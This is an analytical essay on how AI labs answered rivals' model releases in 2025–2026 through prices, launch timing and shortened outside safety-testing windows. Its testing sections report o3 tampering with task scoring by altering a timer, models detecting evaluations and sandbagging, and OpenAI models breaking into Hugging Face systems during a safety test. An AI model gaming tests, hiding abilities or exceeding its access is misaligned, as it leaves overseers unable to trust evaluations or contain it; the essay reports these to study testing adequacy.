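Anthropic released Opus 5 eight days after K3. Opus 5 took first place on the Intelligence Index with 61 points to K3's 57. The Decoder described Opus 5 as a response to price pressure from GPT-5.6 Sol and Chinese competitors.

Anthropic could not have built the model in reply to K3 in only eight days. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the model's training data ran to May 2026, and the launch announcement quotes many early users, including one who had spent a weekend using it and others who had run their own benchmarks. Anthropic must have decided on the model's abilities, and most likely its position in the range, before Moonshot released K3.

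The launch date, 24 July, is the only part of Anthropic's release that could have been a response to Kimi K3. Anthropic hadn't announced a date beforehand, so there is no earlier one to compare it with, and no insider has reported a change of plan. Taboga found no public evidence for commentators' speculation that American developers keep finished models in reserve to answer rivals' releases. The price gives no sign of a late change either, because Anthropic charged the same as it had for Opus 4.8.

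The model launched at most 12 weeks after its training data ended, about the same gap as for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. That is fast, but if Anthropic hurried, it did so mostly before K3.

### What Anthropic tested

In its launch announcement, Anthropic called Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date", based on an automated audit of the model's behaviour before release. In the audit, Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour and was the hardest to trick into helping with misuse. It was also the least likely of Anthropic's models to take reckless actions that would be hard to undo. Anthropic referred readers to the system card for details.

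Anthropic tested Opus 5 for dangerous abilities with companies and government partners, and concluded that it remained behind Mythos 5 in biology research and cyberattacks. The OSS-Fuzz test measures how well a model finds software weaknesses and exploits them with little human help. Opus 5 found about as many weaknesses as Mythos 5 but was far worse at turning them into working attacks. Anthropic had deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, and the model's improvement in cybersecurity came from greater general ability.

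These results affected how much Anthropic restricted the model. Its filters let Opus 5 look for weaknesses in source code but block it from writing attacks, and Anthropic expected them to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Customers would welcome fewer interruptions, because a blocked request falls back to an older model. Competition may have made this more attractive to Anthropic, but the company kept the safeguards similar to those on the previous Opus, 4.8, and made them stricter for a few cyber tasks.

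The reason for the looser filters is the finding that Opus 5 is poor at exploiting the weaknesses it discovers. That is reasonable, though a skilled attacker who can write the attack would mostly need help discovering the weaknesses. The announcement doesn't include testing dates or how long the outside partners had the model, so it doesn't show whether they had less time than usual.

### Distillation again

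In February 2026, five months before K3's release, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of copying Claude by using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with it. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said they were aimed at reasoning, tool use and coding. K3 later did best in those areas. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it trained K3 on such data.

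As with R1, the accusation made the model's success look less like independent ability. Taboga gives a reason to doubt that copying could explain everything. A model that only imitates another learns from the situations its teacher got into, and it gets no lessons on recovering from its own mistakes. If it has a small chance ε of departing from the teacher's path at each step, and the steps are independent, then over a task of T steps:

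chance of at least one departure = 1 − (1 − ε)^T

A model trained only to imitate another, with a 1% chance of error at each step, makes at least one error in 63% of 100-step tasks. A model trained by reinforcement learning practises on its own mistakes, so it can learn to recover from them. K3 did well on long office tasks, coming second to Fable 5 on one benchmark, a result that is hard to achieve by imitation alone. Moonshot could still have trained K3 on Claude's answers first and then used reinforcement learning.

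Not all American developers wanted the government to keep Chinese models out. On 24 July, a large group of technology companies, including most American AI labs, published an open letter on the drawbacks of restricting open-weight models.

### Demand that Moonshot couldn't serve

Within days of the launch, demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions. Huxiu reports that requests had nearly reached the limit of Moonshot's computing capacity. The pause gave American developers some protection, regardless of their own response, because customers who can't sign up for K3 stay with their current provider. Other companies can ease such a shortage by hosting a model once its weights are released, but they need far more hardware for K3 than for R1.

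The shortage also helps explain K3's price. Moonshot charged 100 yuan per million output tokens, 3.7 times the 27 yuan for its previous model, K2.6. DeepSeek's August price rise also followed outages. Large Chinese companies were spending heavily to get more chips. Tencent's capital investment in the second quarter was 52.8 billion yuan, 176% more than a year earlier.

Chinese prices therefore rose in the same weeks that American prices fell. After Anthropic cancelled its planned price increase, K3 cost 50% more per token than Claude Sonnet 5. Analysts at the bank UBS, quoted by Huxiu, saw K3's price as proof that a good Chinese model could sell at a premium, but they also thought that strong open models were forcing the leading companies to charge less. Both views can be true, because customers were comparing Chinese and American models more directly than they had in 2025.

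### From September to the end of the year

OpenAI made its largest change on 22 September, when it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at no more than half the price of the models they replaced. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) compares their prices with those of many competitors.

| Model, 22 September 2026 | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Month's bill |
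|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $70 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.30 | $1.20 | $180 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December | $0.75 | $3.75 | $525 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, peak | $1.32 | $3.96 | $660 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $1,400 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $1,400 |

OpenAI now sold a model for less than DeepSeek's cheapest, at any hour of the day. The hypothetical firm would have paid $800 a month for Luna at the price OpenAI set in June, but only $70 for the new Luna by late September. A few rivals were cheaper still, including Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash at $56.

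Sol's bill fell from $4,000 to $1,400 over the same period, but the two figures aren't quite comparable because OpenAI had introduced a more powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier in September. Sol was now in the middle of OpenAI's range and cost the same as Anthropic's mid-priced model. Anthropic seems to have lowered its Opus prices too. Franzen puts GPT-6 Sol at half the token price of Claude Opus 5.5, which implies that Opus 5.5 costs $4 for input and $20 for output, a fifth less than Opus 5.

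Some of these prices are temporary. Google will double the prices of Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027, to $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output. OpenAI told Franzen that its new prices for Sol and Luna were permanent. DeepSeek had also called its prices permanent in May, but raised them 12 weeks later.

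## Whether faster releases shortened safety testing

If a developer launches two weeks early in response to a rival's release, it has to save that time somewhere, and the obvious possibility is that it shortens safety testing.

Developers seldom publish the dates of their own tests, but they or their outside testers often report when the outside testers received a model and when they had to finish. Those dates suggest that the time outside testers were given shrank mostly before R1. Since then, some have had more time and others less.

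### Four ways to launch sooner

A developer that keeps a finished model in reserve can release it whenever a rival makes news. This doesn't have to reduce testing, and the developer can even use the wait to test more. Some commentators suspected that American companies released such models in response to Kimi K3 but, as Taboga noted, "no public evidence confirms it".

OpenAI held GPT-4 for months before releasing it, but a company may do that simply because a model isn't ready. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, lists testing periods from system cards and evaluators' reports. One entry is slight evidence against the idea that developers keep finished models in reserve. Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, so Anthropic was apparently still changing the model less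 than two weeks before launching it on 5 February. Keeping a finished model in reserve would also be expensive, since it earns nothing before its release and a rival may overtake it.

A developer can also test early versions while it is still training the model, then repeat the most important tests at the end. OpenAI (2024) did this with o1-preview and o1-mini. The gap between training and launch can then get shorter while the total amount of testing stays the same or grows, but there is a risk that the model changes after the tests.

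Of the four methods, only cutting tests always leaves the developer knowing less at launch. The developer can drop some tests or give people less time to do them.

A developer can launch a product before publishing its safety report, as OpenAI did with deep research and Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developer may have run every test it planned, but outsiders can't check that until the report appears.

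### What OpenAI's testers told the Financial Times

In April 2025, less than three months after R1, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reprints the article. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said it had become less thorough. OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models. Some had less than a week to test o3, which OpenAI hoped to launch as early as the following week. GPT-4's testers had six months before its launch in March 2023, and one said that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months.

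OpenAI didn't deny that testing took less time. It said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and still tested models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks.

OpenAI saved effort in testing GPT-4.5, a large general-purpose model it released in February 2025. According to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2025), the company chose to reuse difficult prompts from the red teaming of o3-mini and deep research instead of having people red-team GPT-4.5 directly. The model avoided unsafe answers to 51% of one set and 46% of the other, so the prompts were still hard enough to be informative. Rerunning old prompts is much faster than writing new ones, but it mostly reveals kinds of fault that somebody has already found. This shortcut was easier to justify for GPT-4.5 than it would have been for o3, because GPT-4.5 scored below OpenAI's existing models on most tests of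 dangerous abilities.

Criddle also reported that OpenAI had only partly kept a commitment to train special versions of its models, for example on specialised data about viruses, to find out how dangerous they could become. It had done so only in a limited way, with an older and weaker model. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the only such result in o3-mini's safety report was for GPT-4o. These tests are expensive because they require outside experts, new data, engineers' time and computing power. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that companies that skip them could be underestimating the worst risks of their models. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed method for this kind of test. It did run one on gpt-oss that summer, but it was about to release that model's weights publicly.

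Another complaint was that OpenAI ran tests on "checkpoints", versions saved before training ended, and then released slightly different models. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched.

OpenAI's own results for o1-preview show that a late checkpoint can differ considerably from the final model. OpenAI gave both versions the same hacking challenges, with 12 attempts at each. The near-final version solved 26.7% of the high-school-level challenges and 2.5% of the professional ones, while the final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. OpenAI found and published this difference, and the final model was still weak enough for a Low rating in cybersecurity. However, anyone who tested only the near-final version would have measured about a third of the final model's success rate on professional challenges.

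Criddle's article supports the claim that competition shortened testing more strongly than the claim that R1 did. People familiar with the matter blamed "competitive pressures", and Criddle named Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as the rivals. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on the financial site Investing.com, mentions DeepSeek as general background to OpenAI's hurry but attributes no remark about it to any of the eight sources.

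### How long outside testers had

*OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarizes the change as a drop in testing time from months to days. That compares the longest known testing period with some of the shortest and leaves out the two years between them. The table gives more of the dates. Most of the entries for OpenAI's models come from METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, for example by carrying out long tasks without human help.

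| Launch | Model | Tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI's testers | six months |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI's red teamers | about ten weeks before launch |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days, after 8 days with an earlier version |
| *20 January 2025* | *DeepSeek R1* | – | – |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | most of the work in one week |
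| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | three weeks |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo | less than a week |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | two weeks |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
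| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |

OpenAI published the figures for o1-preview and GPT-4.5. It wrote in the o3 and o4-mini system card that METR's work took 15 days, while METR reported three weeks. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 figure comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), and the GPT-4 figure comes from Criddle. The rest come from miclchen, who compiled the list with the help of an AI model and advises readers to check the originals. The list covers only models with a published testing period, so it leaves out GPT-5.2, for example, and may be unrepresentative.

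METR had only six days with o1-preview, four months before R1 came out, so such short testing windows didn't begin as a response to R1. After R1, OpenAI gave METR more time with its main reasoning models. This doesn't contradict Criddle's sources, who said that *some* testers had less than a week for o3, because OpenAI could have given METR 15 days and another group five.

OpenAI's red teamers had also lost most of their testing time before R1 was released. Criddle reported that they had six months to test GPT-4. They had about ten weeks with GPT-4o before its launch, and five or six weeks with o1-preview and o1-mini, which they began testing in early August 2024. That was a drop of about three-quarters in 18 months, a period when OpenAI's strongest competitors were other American companies.

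GPT-4o is the best example of the pressure to release quickly before R1. OpenAI launched it the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that summer that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date. Red teamers had ten weeks, but they do different work from the staff who measure catastrophic risks, so the two accounts can both be true. Red teaming continued until late June, about six weeks after the public launch. A single figure for a model's testing time may not show that one kind of test had ample time while another was rushed.

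Anthropic gave the British institute less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week with each Opus model. Anthropic acknowledged that it had given testers of Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short notice". No insider has reported that a competitor's release caused any of these short testing periods, and Anthropic hadn't announced launch dates that could show whether it was hurrying.

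The importance of the release may explain some of the variation. GPT-5 was a new flagship, whereas GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a programming model from a family METR already knew. Charnock and colleagues think lighter access might suit minor updates. Opus 4.6 is the clearest case in the list of a short window leaving a question unanswered, even though its release less than 11 weeks after Opus 4.5 makes it sound like a minor update too. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of it because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time.

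The figures also measure slightly different things. The week for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is how long most of METR's work took, while the seven days for GPT-4.5 is how long METR had access. Neither includes the time a developer needs to act on the results. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its launch and delivered preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before that model's launch. If METR had found a serious problem in either model, OpenAI would probably have had to postpone the release to fix it.

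### What a week of testing can miss

Suppose a model has a fault that testers would take 60 days to find on average, and that they are equally likely to find it on any day they are still looking. The chance that they find it within a given time is:

chance of finding the fault = 1 − e^(−days of testing / average days to find it)

The table compares this fault with one that takes only five days to find on average.

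| Days of testing | Chance of finding the 60-day fault | Chance of finding the 5-day fault |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 45% |
| 7 | 11% | 75% |
| 28 | 37% | more than 99% |
| 180 | 95% | almost 100% |

Testers can usually find an easy fault in a week, but they will probably miss a hard one. If a model had ten hard faults, and each took an average of 60 days to find, testers would find about one of them in a week, four in four weeks and nine or ten in six months. The 60-day average is only illustrative, but it is plausible, since a GPT-4 tester described dangerous abilities that took two months to emerge.

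OpenAI's defence was that it had become more efficient. By the same formula, testers would have to work about 26 times faster to find the hard fault as reliably in seven days as in 180. Automation can easily achieve that for tests that run thousands of fixed questions, but it is much less likely to for work that depends on an expert noticing something odd and thinking of a new experiment.

A company can also add testers. In this example, four teams searching independently for a week have the same chance of success as one team searching for four weeks. Microsoft's red team had more than 70 experts working on GPT-5 over several weeks, according to miclchen, so the length of a testing window can understate how much testing took place. But every team still has to learn how the model behaves and adapt its tools before it can find much, which makes very short windows worse than the formula suggests.

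According to OpenAI, METR found that o1-preview and o1-mini were no better at long, independent tasks than the best public model. But small changes to the software through which the models used tools improved their results substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR therefore couldn't say with confidence how capable the models might become with better software. More testing time could have reduced that uncertainty, though it wouldn't necessarily have revealed a danger.

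METR had two or three weeks to evaluate o3 and was still cautious about its findings. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR as saying that it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools, and that it expected better results from the model with more effort.

Short tests can still uncover important problems that occur often enough. METR caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. In one task, making a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by altering the timer so the program appeared to take almost no time. At that rate, a handful of attempts would probably have been enough to find the tampering.

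### Limits other than time

In July 2026, the month Moonshot released Kimi K3, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time before launches, in some cases days instead of weeks. The Axios article, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, attributes the shorter testing time to the pace of development and the rising cost of computing. It doesn't mention K3.

Testers also often have to share one connection to a model, with a cap on its use. If four groups share a connection that one group could fully use by itself, each gets about as much testing in four weeks as it would in one week alone. In the example above, that would cut a group's chance of finding the hard fault from 37% to 11%, even though the official testing window would look generous.

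Good tests are also becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said it had been asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying 20 for a test would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million, before the cost of running any models. One leading AI company told Canal not to worry, because its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

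Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thought the testing windows were short, access was limited and tests were expensive because companies let outsiders test their unreleased models voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". A tester who demands two more weeks risks getting no access next time, and no contract or law prevents a company that wants to answer a rival quickly from refusing. This also makes testers' public complaints more credible, because complaining could lose them access.

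More testing time wouldn't solve every problem. Chan said that models increasingly cheat on tests and detect when they are being evaluated. A model that behaves well only because it has detected a test could pass four weeks of testing as easily as one.

### Europe's 20 working days

In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. For companies that sign it, the code treats at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a separate 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems.

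Few of the known testing windows come close to the standard of 20 business days. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before the launch, but its evaluation took three weeks, and it is unclear whether it had access for the whole period. The British institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the standard. This doesn't prove that Anthropic broke the code, because the word "most" allows exceptions.

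Charnock and colleagues make the case for the longer period. In one to three weeks, testers can try known prompts and public benchmarks, which reveal the obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, build suitable tools for the model or repeat tests that went wrong. With more time they can do all of this, and they are also less likely to raise a false alarm, which could benefit the developer.

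Longer testing windows also have drawbacks. A developer has to assign staff to help the testers, and it may have to delay the launch. The model may also change so much in four weeks that the testers study a different version from the one customers get. The hacking results for o1-preview show that this is a real problem. Testers can't easily get both a long window and the final model unless the developer is willing to finish the model and then wait to release it.

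A fixed minimum testing period would matter most to a developer that wants to respond quickly to a challenger. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 eight days after K3. Under a strict four-week rule, it could have done so only if testers had received the model by 26 June, almost three weeks before Moonshot released K3. A company could still answer a rival within days, but only with a model that was already well into testing. The rule would also protect cautious companies, because a developer that chooses to wait four weeks gives its competitors a head start unless they have to wait too.

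Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Criddle that no regulation required companies to inform the public about their models' frightening abilities, and that the companies were under great pressure to race each other.

### Testing during training

Some testers think the main safety tests should come earlier than the weeks before a launch. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued in July 2026 that public release was no longer the most important moment for preventing harm, because a capable model with bad goals could do damage while its developer was still training or testing it. The week before, during a safety test, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. A longer wait between the test and the launch wouldn't have prevented the break-in.

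OpenAI wrote in the system cards for GPT-4.5 and o3 that tests on a fully trained model let outsiders give only limited assurances. One reason is "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately hides what it can do. A tester who has followed the model through training might notice its scores on dangerous tasks suddenly fall while its other abilities keep improving, but someone who sees only the finished model has no earlier results to compare it with. According to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*, METR said of its work on o3 that testing a model's abilities before launch was not enough on its own to manage the risk, and it called for more openness about how companies develop models.

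Developers already do some testing themselves during development. OpenAI ran automated tests on GPT-4.5 throughout its training and again on the version it launched. Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet both during development and before release, according to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a post on the forum LessWrong. METR's one-week testing windows therefore understate how long these two models were tested.

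Outside testers usually get access much later. OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024 and was selling an early version as part of deep research by February, yet some testers had less than a week with the model in April. OpenAI's later *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outside teams early checkpoints of GPT-5. The teams studied the model's ability to work independently, deceive people, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems.

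Companies have reasons to be wary of going further. A half-trained model can reveal trade secrets, and testers who work for several developers could accidentally carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and records of who looked at what. Developers would also need staff to run the arrangement for months instead of days.

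Early tests can't replace testing the final model. Developers often add safety training and filters near the end, so a tester who sees only early versions can't judge how well those protections work. The most sensible schedule would be to do the slow work, such as designing new experiments and probing for hidden abilities, during the months of training, and then repeat the key tests on the version customers will get. A developer under pressure from a rival could still rush those final tests, but it would have much less testing left to cut.

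## When incumbents match a challenger and when they ignore it

Incumbents usually responded to a challenger in one or two areas and ignored the rest. The table lists the main cases. "Unclear" means the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

| Incumbent and challenger | Price | Release date | Openness | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, after ChatGPT | – | Bard possibly a few months early | Kept closed | Faster reviews and lower launch scores |
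| OpenAI, after R1 | Kept o1's price, added the cheaper o3-mini | o3-mini on schedule, deep research possibly early | Published gpt-oss six months later | Late system card for deep research, extra tests for gpt-oss |
| Google, after R1 | Already lower | No clear change | Kept closed | Late Gemini 2.5 Pro report, probably unrelated to R1 |
| Anthropic, after R1 | Kept | No clear change | Kept closed | No known change |
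| Meta, after R1 | Already free | Postponed Llama 4 | Open at first, later closed for its best model | Thin documentation |
| Alibaba, after DeepSeek's V2 and R1 | Cut by up to 97% | Qwen2.5-Max probably early | No clear change | Unclear |
| Baidu, after V2 and R1 | Made some models and its chatbot free | Free chatbot ahead of its own deadline | Published Ernie 4.5 | Unclear |
| Tencent, after V2 and R1 | Cut, or made free | Unclear | Put R1 in its own products | Unclear |
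| OpenAI, after Gemini 3 | Raised by 40% | GPT-5.2 probably early, by 20 days at most | Kept closed | System card on time, length of tests unclear |
| OpenAI, after Kimi K3 | Cut | Unclear | Kept closed | Strengthened, for other reasons |
| Anthropic, after K3 | Kept for Opus, cancelled a rise for Sonnet | Unclear | Kept closed | Similar to the previous Opus |
| Google, after K3 | Halved for Flash | Unclear | Kept closed | Unclear |

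Companies matched on price more often than on anything else. Only OpenAI and Baidu clearly changed their policy and released model weights. There is much less evidence on safeguards, and Google's response to ChatGPT is the only case in which internal records show a company relaxing its launch requirements soon after a rival's release.

### Fighting one rival to frighten the next

Economists have long asked why an established firm would fight a newcomer when fighting costs it money. Reinhard Selten described this puzzle in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). In his example, a chain has shops in 20 towns, and in each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop too. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the competitor earns 1 from something else. If the competitor enters and the chain shares the market, each earns 2. If the chain starts a price war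 instead, both earn nothing.

A price war in the first town might deter the other 19 competitors. By the 20th town there is nobody left to deter, so the chain will share the market and earn 2. The 19th competitor can work this out, and can see that a price war in its own town wouldn't change what happens in the last one. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so every competitor enters and the chain earns 40 in total. If it had fought the first three and the other 17 had then stayed away, it would have earned 85. Selten accepted the logic but admitted that he would fight in the chain's position.

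Two papers published in 1982 offered a way out, *Reputation and Imperfect Information* by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. Both suppose that competitors aren't sure what kind of firm they face. A few incumbents might fight every time, whatever it costs, and an ordinary incumbent can gain by behaving like one of them. In Selten's example, a fight costs the chain 2, but each later competitor that stays away is worth an extra 3. With Selten's payoffs, Kreps and Wilson's solution is that a competitor stays out if:

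chance that the chain always fights > (1/2) ^ number of towns left

A chance of just over 3% is enough to deter entry when five towns are left, and about one in a million is enough when 20 are left.

Incumbents probably cut prices to keep their customers, with little hope of deterring challengers. A price war could hardly have driven R1 off the market, because other companies could keep selling it even if DeepSeek failed. The response to R1 also did not discourage Moonshot and other Chinese developers from releasing strong open models. AI developers face one challenger after another, and Altman has said he expects to declare code reds for years to come.

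Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (2008), studied how other airlines responded to the American low-cost airline Southwest from 1993 to 2004. They looked for routes on which Southwest already served the airports at both ends but didn't yet fly between them. Southwest was much more likely to start flying such a route soon, so the other airlines had a warning. More than half of the total drop in their fares that Southwest caused came before it began flying the route.

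The airlines cut fares only on the routes Southwest threatened to enter and left fares unchanged at competing airports in the same cities. Goolsbee and Syverson found mixed evidence on whether the airlines were trying to keep Southwest out or preparing for its entry.

AI developers may also cut prices before a challenger arrives. OpenAI was considering large cuts five weeks before K3's release, partly because it expected Anthropic to cut prices first. Anyone who counts only the cuts made after a release will miss this effect and may credit the wrong challenger.

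### When a price cut pays

Suppose an incumbent has revenue of 100 and spends 40 serving its customers, for a profit of 60. If it responds to a cheaper rival by cutting its price by 20% and keeps every customer, its revenue falls to 80 while its costs stay at 40, so its profit falls to 40.

If it ignores the rival, it keeps its price and loses some customers, along with the cost of serving them:

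profit from ignoring the rival = 60 × (1 − share of customers lost)

This equals 40 when a third of the customers leave. The price cut pays only if the incumbent would otherwise lose more than that. The general rule is:

cut the price if the share of customers who would leave > price cut / profit margin

The table applies the rule to margins of 60% and 83%. The higher margin is about what DeepSeek reported for its API in 2026.

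| Price cut | Customers who must otherwise leave, at a 60% margin | At an 83% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 80% | Never pays | 96% |
| 96% | Never pays | Never pays |

The last row shows roughly how much OpenAI would have had to cut o1's price to match R1's. At that price, OpenAI would have lost money on every sale even with a margin of 83%, so it had good reason to keep o1's price and offer a model that was cheaper to run.

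The rule leaves out new customers. If no existing customers were going to leave, a 20% price cut at a 60% margin would have to bring in 50% more customers to pay for itself. That is hard to achieve in a mature market but quite possible in one growing as fast as AI.

It also assumes that the incumbent saves money when customers leave. A developer that has rented its chips for several years must pay for them whether anyone uses them or not. Losing 20% of its customers then costs it 20% of its revenue with no savings to offset the loss, so the price cut is worth making if more than a fifth would otherwise leave. Spare capacity therefore makes a company more willing to match a challenger, and a shortage makes it less willing.

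Falling costs can make large cuts affordable. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026 after reporting efficiency gains that, taken together, could have reduced its costs by about 30%. If those were the only savings, Luna must have had a margin of at least 71% beforehand for the new price to cover the cost of serving it:

highest original cost = new price / share of cost remaining = 20 / 0.70 = 28.6

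A company with a margin that large can survive a price war for some time, but the margin also gives rivals plenty of room to undercut the company.

### Why the cheap models get the discounts

An incumbent rarely has just one price. Suppose it gets 80 in revenue from an expensive model and 20 from a cheap one, with a 60% margin on each. A low-priced rival would take half of the cheap model's customers but only a tenth of the expensive model's. The incumbent could prevent the loss on either model by cutting that model's price by 20%.

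| | Profit if it ignores the rival | Profit if it cuts the price by 20% | Gain or loss from cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 6.0 | 8.0 | +2.0 |
| Expensive model | 43.2 | 32.0 | −11.2 |
| Both | 49.2 | 40.0 | −9.2 |

An incumbent should discount its cheap model and keep the price of its expensive one unchanged. Customers of the cheap model are more likely to leave because they chose it for its price, and discounting it costs little because it brings in little revenue. Baidu did this with its light Ernie models in 2024, and OpenAI did it with Luna in July 2026. Some airlines applied the same principle when they cut fares only where Southwest threatened them.

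A company that offers a cheaper model risks having its own customers switch to it. If the company loses almost all of its profit on those customers, the gain of 2 disappears once customers worth 3.3 in revenue have switched, which is only about 4% of the expensive model's sales. Companies can limit this by reserving some features for the expensive model, as OpenAI did with o1's ability to interpret images.

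This arrangement stops working when a rival competes directly with the expensive model, as K3 and Claude Opus 5 did before OpenAI cut Sol's price. After R1's release, by contrast, Anthropic could expect to lose few customers because Claude was better than R1 at programming.

### How many customers actually left

The best public evidence comes from OpenRouter, which connects developers to many companies' models. Taboga estimated its traffic for the week of R1's release, a year later, and just after K3's release. The last column is the total minus the leading American developers' closed models, so it includes any open models those developers released.

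| Week beginning | All models, trillions of tokens | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Their share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% | 0.19 |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% | 2.88 |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% | 44.81 |

The four American developers handled nearly 40 times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January 2025, but everyone else's traffic grew more than 230-fold. In a market growing this fast, a company can lose most of its share without losing any existing business.

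In the first year after R1, the four companies' share hardly moved. That suggests Anthropic was right to expect few customers to leave, although OpenAI's cheaper models may have helped keep the group's share up. The share then collapsed in the first half of 2026, and the American companies made their deepest price cuts that summer. This sequence fits the rule that a price cut is worthwhile only when enough customers are ready to leave.

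Much of the new traffic probably exists only because it is cheap. Taboga cites a developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted programming costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. Someone who leaves a program running all night at the lower price may never have been a customer at the higher one. If the four had kept a 62% share, they would have had 36 trillion tokens a week, nearly three times their actual traffic, but that difference probably overstates their loss.

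Token counts don't measure revenue either, but even if the four companies' average price had fallen by three-quarters over those 18 months, their income from OpenRouter would still have risen almost tenfold. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than most customers can.

The model is only part of what other customers buy. Taboga points out that companies build programming agents into their own systems, with permissions, passwords and tests designed around one supplier's model. Banks and hospitals also need a supplier they can hold to a contract, and a downloaded model doesn't come with one. A study he cites, based on OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, found that closed models handled about 80% of tokens at an average price of $1.86 per million tokens. Open models cost $0.23 per million and performed about 90% as well.

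These ties hold only until the savings justify the trouble of switching. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. For a company with a huge bill, even a modest percentage discount can save enough to justify the move.

Later events also lend some support to the companies that ignored the argument that R1 had made data centres unnecessary. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled between April 2025 and April 2026, from $44 billion to $82 billion. Cheaper models increased total computing use, as Nadella had predicted, citing the Jevons paradox.

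### Release dates and other people's losses

A developer can make a similar calculation about its launch date. Releasing a model early pays if:

profit from the extra sales > added chance of a serious incident × the company's own loss from it

Suppose launching two weeks early would earn a company $20 million but raise the chance of a serious incident by half a percentage point, and the incident would cost the company $1 billion. The added risk has an expected cost of $5 million, so the company launches early and expects to come out $15 million ahead.

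If the same incident would also do $10 billion of damage to other people, the expected cost rises by $50 million to $55 million, nearly three times the benefit. The early launch is then bad for society but still good for the company. With these numbers, the company would wait only if it expected to bear at least $4 billion of the damage itself, through lawsuits, lost customers or a lower share price.

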